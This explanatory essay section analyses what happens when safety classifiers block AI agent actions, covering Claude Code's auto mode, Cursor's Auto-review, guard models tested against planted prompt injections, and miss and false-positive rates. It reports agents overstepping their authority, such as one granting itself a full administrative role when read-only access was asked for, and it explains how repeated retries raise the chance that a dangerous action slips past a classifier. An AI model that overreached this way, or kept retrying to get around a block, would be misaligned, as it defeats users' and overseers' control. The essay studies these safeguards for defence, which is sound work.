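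A developer could train a fallback model on flagged requests, most of which may be harmless if attacks are rare. The safe-completion reward that Yuan and colleagues used for GPT-5 would suit this training, since it scores a useful, safe overview higher than either a refusal or a dangerous answer. This could raise $q$ without raising $h$, at least for questions that can be answered usefully without the dangerous details.

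## Letting an agent continue after a blocked action

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking many actions, such as running commands, editing files and fetching web pages. A safety classifier can check each action before it runs. A chat system can hand a wrongly flagged question to a fallback model, but the classifier checks an agent at every step, so even one with a low false-positive rate will wrongly block some actions in most long tasks.

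Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent. The chance that a task of $n$ harmless actions has at least one wrong block is

$$1-(1-0.004)^n$$

This is about 55% for 200 actions and 98% for 1,000.

Most blocks may also be wrong, because dangerous actions are rare. In the first section's example, one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier catches 83% of those, but about five blocks in six are wrong.

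### Ending the task, asking the user or continuing

If every block ends the task, the system loses 55% of harmless 200-action tasks, some of them after hours of work.

If the agent asked the user whether to allow each blocked action, it would ask an average of 0.8 unnecessary questions per task. An agent working overnight would have to wait until morning for an answer, and a user who sees many such questions may stop reading them.

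The system can also tell the agent that an action was blocked and why, then let it look for a safer way to continue. If the agent recovers from nine in ten wrong blocks, only 0.04% of harmless actions stop the task, and the chance of losing a 200-action task falls to about 8%. By the first section's argument, this allows a stricter classifier. One that wrongly blocked 4% of harmless actions would lose no more tasks than the original did when every block ended the task.

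The robot in the wet-floor example kept proposing the same blocked step because its surroundings had not changed. A language-model agent can read the refusal and propose something different. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, a blocked agent receives short feedback and proposes a revised action from the same state.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user for permission before running most commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier makes these decisions instead (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). Auto mode became the default on several subscription plans in August, and Anthropic's documentation now lists it as the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

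According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, because the user can check such edits through version control. The classifier reviews shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and tasks that the agent hands to other agents. It first runs a fast yes-or-no check, and the same model then reasons about whatever that check flagged.

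The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and hostile text on a web page can't influence it directly. But the classifier also lacks facts that appear only in those results, such as who owns a job that the agent is about to cancel.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as the action's result, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. In most sessions, the only reason included is the name of the rule that the action matched, such as "Data Exfiltration". In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the assignment, but the agent could still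 have completed the task with a narrower role.

A retry can also give the classifier information it lacked. The classifier blocks a command to delete a folder if the command identifies the folder only by a variable whose value the classifier can't see. If the agent retries with the exact path, the classifier can judge what the command would delete, and that block no longer applies.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, and these errors were independent, it would almost never block three in a row, and reaching 20 blocks would take 5,000 actions on average. So when harmless work reaches either limit, the errors are probably related. Anthropic says the usual cause is missing information about the user's infrastructure, which an administrator can supply.

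The user can also approve a blocked action, either from a list of recent blocks or in a message that names the specific danger. To approve a force push, which overwrites the history of a shared code branch, the message must name the branch. General permission to force-push isn't enough.

Anthropic argues that letting the agent continue makes false positives "survivable", because each one requires a single retry and the agent usually finds another way to do the task. It does not publish how often agents recover.

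At launch, repeated blocks ended a run if no user was present. According to the current documentation, the agent now keeps working, though the blocked actions are still not carried out. This prevents a cluster of wrong blocks from ending a long unattended task, but it also removes a limit on an agent that keeps trying to do something harmful.

### Error rates

Anthropic tested both stages of the classifier on three sets of actions:

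| Test set | Measure | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' sessions | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is based on only 9 of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss a larger share of those.

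In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to a force push.

The 55% estimate for a 200-action task assumes that the 0.4% rate applies to every action. If it applies only to reviewed actions and the classifier reviews 60 of the 200, the chance of at least one wrong block is about 21%. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer team found blocks, right or wrong, in roughly 10% of its sessions. Wrong blocks alone would produce that figure if they occurred independently at a 0.4% rate and each session had about 26 reviewed actions. Longer sessions could also produce it if wrong blocks cluster in a few of them.

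### Comparison with human approvers

Human approval is an easy standard to beat. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests, although they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

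The gap is large, but the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose by approving a bad command. The study also used obvious dangers, so it doesn't show how auto mode and people compare on subtle ones. It measured only recall, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because the figures leave out how often sessions in each mode were flagged.

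Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught (the negative flips described in the first section). Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

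### Ambiguous requests

An independent test produced much worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to delete old code branches or stored files, cancel computing jobs, or restart services. In one, the user remarks that an old job "could use attention". Each test environment contained items the user had authorised the agent to change and similar ones it had to leave alone.

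The researchers examined 253 actions that changed something. They counted an action as unsafe if it affected anything the user hadn't authorised.

| Actions | Unsafe and blocked | Unsafe and allowed | Safe and blocked | Safe and allowed | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits inside the project | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |
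| All | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The 81% miss rate is higher than Anthropic's 17% partly because it includes file edits that auto mode allows without review. Leaving those edits out lowers the rate to 70%. One task, deleting stored files, accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. In that task, a file inside the project stood in for cloud storage, so editing the file counted as deleting stored data. Deleting data from real cloud storage would normally require a command that the classifier reviews. Without that task, the miss rate over all actions is 64%.

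The rest of the difference comes mostly from the choice of requests. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Telling these targets apart often requires knowing who owns a job or which service is in use, and the classifier doesn't see the results that contain this information. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their miss rate directly with Anthropic's.

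The false-positive rates also have different denominators. Anthropic's 0.4% is a share of ordinary actions, most of them plainly harmless, while the 19.8% is a share of safe actions that changed something, in tasks designed to be ambiguous. One mistake could count several times, because the agent sometimes retried the parts of a blocked command one by one. These retries added to the number of false positives from restarting services, which made up 13 of the 22.

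So both sets of results can be right. Auto mode seldom interferes with routine coding, but it is unreliable at determining whether a vague request covers a particular target. The independent test ran one model once per request and used Claude Opus to judge the actions. A human annotator agreed with 44 of 50 sampled judgements.

The agent safely completed 38 tasks (29.7%) without permission checks and 42 (32.8%) when given the same requests in auto mode. Wrong blocks therefore didn't cancel out the benefit of correct ones, even at this high error rate. But the benefit was small, and the result doesn't show how many tasks failed because of a wrong block.

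The classifier wrongly blocked safe actions more often when the stakes were higher: 9.2% in low-impact settings and 34.8% in high-impact ones, such as live services. Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a high-risk action instead of refusing it. That would suit a system in which the agent normally continues after a block and asks the user only about actions that could do serious damage.

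### Cursor's Auto-review

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, uses a similar design. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a small classifier model that can open files in the project before deciding whether to block an action. If the agent tries to run a script, the classifier can read the script first. It returns an explanation with each block so that the agent can narrow the action or choose another tool.

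The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. Gomes and McPeak take this as a sign that agents usually recover without help. That inference depends on how many actions the classifier reviews per chat, which they don't report. If it reviewed ten and blocks were independent, about 34% of chats would have a block, so a 7% interruption rate would mean that agents recovered without help in most of those chats. If it reviewed two, about 8% of chats would have a block, and nearly every block could have led to an interruption.

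They also don't publish miss or false-positive rates, although they tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled examples from internal use and on synthetic dangerous cases. The 4% includes both correct and mistaken blocks, and without those rates readers can't tell how many there are of each.

During testing, Cursor's engineers looked for cases that the classifier allowed on some runs and blocked on others. They treated these as a sign of unclear instructions, which they then tightened. Such inconsistency matters more when the agent may try again, because a second attempt can succeed by chance even if the first block was correct.

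### Guards that give reasons

Blocking an agent without an explanation can make it fail more often and cost more to run. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under ordinary security restrictions, such as limited network access and read-only folders. The agents were not warned about the restrictions, which appeared to them as system errors. Under the strictest settings, success rates fell by 7 to 18 percentage points and costs rose by 16% to 167%. Most of the additional failures were agents that ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution. Seven tasks had no permitted solution, so better explanations would not have prevented all of the failures.

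In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to handle a blocked action, ending the task or returning feedback to the agent. They trained a guard model to judge each action and explain its verdict, then tested agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants an attacker's instructions in text the agent reads. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed.

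| Response to a flagged action | GPT-4o agent | Qwen2.5-14B agent |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2 / 26.9 | 17.6 / 42.6 |
| End the task | 1.0 / 20.8 | 1.1 / 36.5 |
| Return feedback and continue | 1.2 / 42.8 | 1.8 / 42.7 |

The GPT-4o agent succeeded at its tasks twice as often when it received feedback after a blocked action as when the block ended the task, and almost no additional attacks succeeded. The version that ended tasks also had a separate input filter, which may account for part of the difference.

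False positives help explain why ending the task did so much damage. The guard's published accuracy and recall on recorded AgentDojo sessions imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of safe actions. If those errors were independent, more than half of ten-action tasks would include at least one.

The content of the feedback also matters. On another benchmark, 26% of attacks on the Qwen agent succeeded when it received only a safety rating, compared with 7% when it received the guard's full analysis. Its task success was 52% with the rating and 58% with the analysis.

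*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard with three verdicts: proceed, refuse, and update. The guard returns "update" when a legitimate task has picked up a harmful step, along with feedback on how to drop that step and continue. Across four agents and two kinds of planted instruction, adding the guard cut average attack success from 74% to 10% and raised average task success from 28% to 69%.

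The same researchers re-tested ToolSafe on three of the agents and found that task success averaged only about 8%, lower than with no guard. They attribute this partly to ToolSafe's generic hint that the agent should try safer tools. The result calls for some caution because the researchers developed a competing method, but it suggests that the benefit of feedback depends heavily on the wording and the agent.

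Helping agents correct refused actions doesn't always help them finish more tasks. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks actions against formally specified rules instead of using a learned classifier. Agents corrected refused actions more often when they received feedback than when they received only a refusal, but overall task success did not change significantly.

A detailed reason could also help an agent under an attacker's influence reword a harmful action. *StepGuard* (2026) replaces a blocked action with a prompt to reflect and hides the guard's reasoning from the agent. Claude Code names only the matched rule, which reveals more than StepGuard does but less than a full explanation would.

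### Persistence and training

Davidovich and colleagues found that, when restrictions stopped an action, some agents retried, some looked for another route and some gave up.

As with redrawing text after a rejection, extra attempts give a dangerous action more chances to pass. Suppose the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and the agent makes up to three attempts at the same harmful result. If the classifier's errors are independent, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is $1-0.83^3$, or about 43%, compared with 17% if the first block ended the task. An agent that takes the block seriously wouldn't try for the same result again, so the safety of continuing depends on the agent as well as the classifier.

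A limit on repeated blocks reduces this risk. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a guard that allows a set number of retries, then blocks the action permanently and sends a person the full history. A low limit works well if the classifier's wrong blocks are mostly isolated, but it will often interrupt harmless work if they come in clusters.

There is little evidence that developers train agents to respond well to blocks. Anthropic's accounts of auto mode describe the instruction that accompanies a refusal but don't mention training agents to handle refusals. Sun and colleagues trained their guard but not the agents. Mou and colleagues also trained their guard separately from the agents. They report that agents sometimes fail to make full use of the feedback, and they leave joint training to future work.

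Robot controllers have learned to work within a safety filter by training with it on, and an agent could similarly train with its classifier on. Rewarding the agent only for finishing tasks would encourage it to take dangerous routes that the classifier misses, so the reward would also have to depend on whether the agent respected the reason for the block. A developer would need something more reliable than the classifier to judge that.
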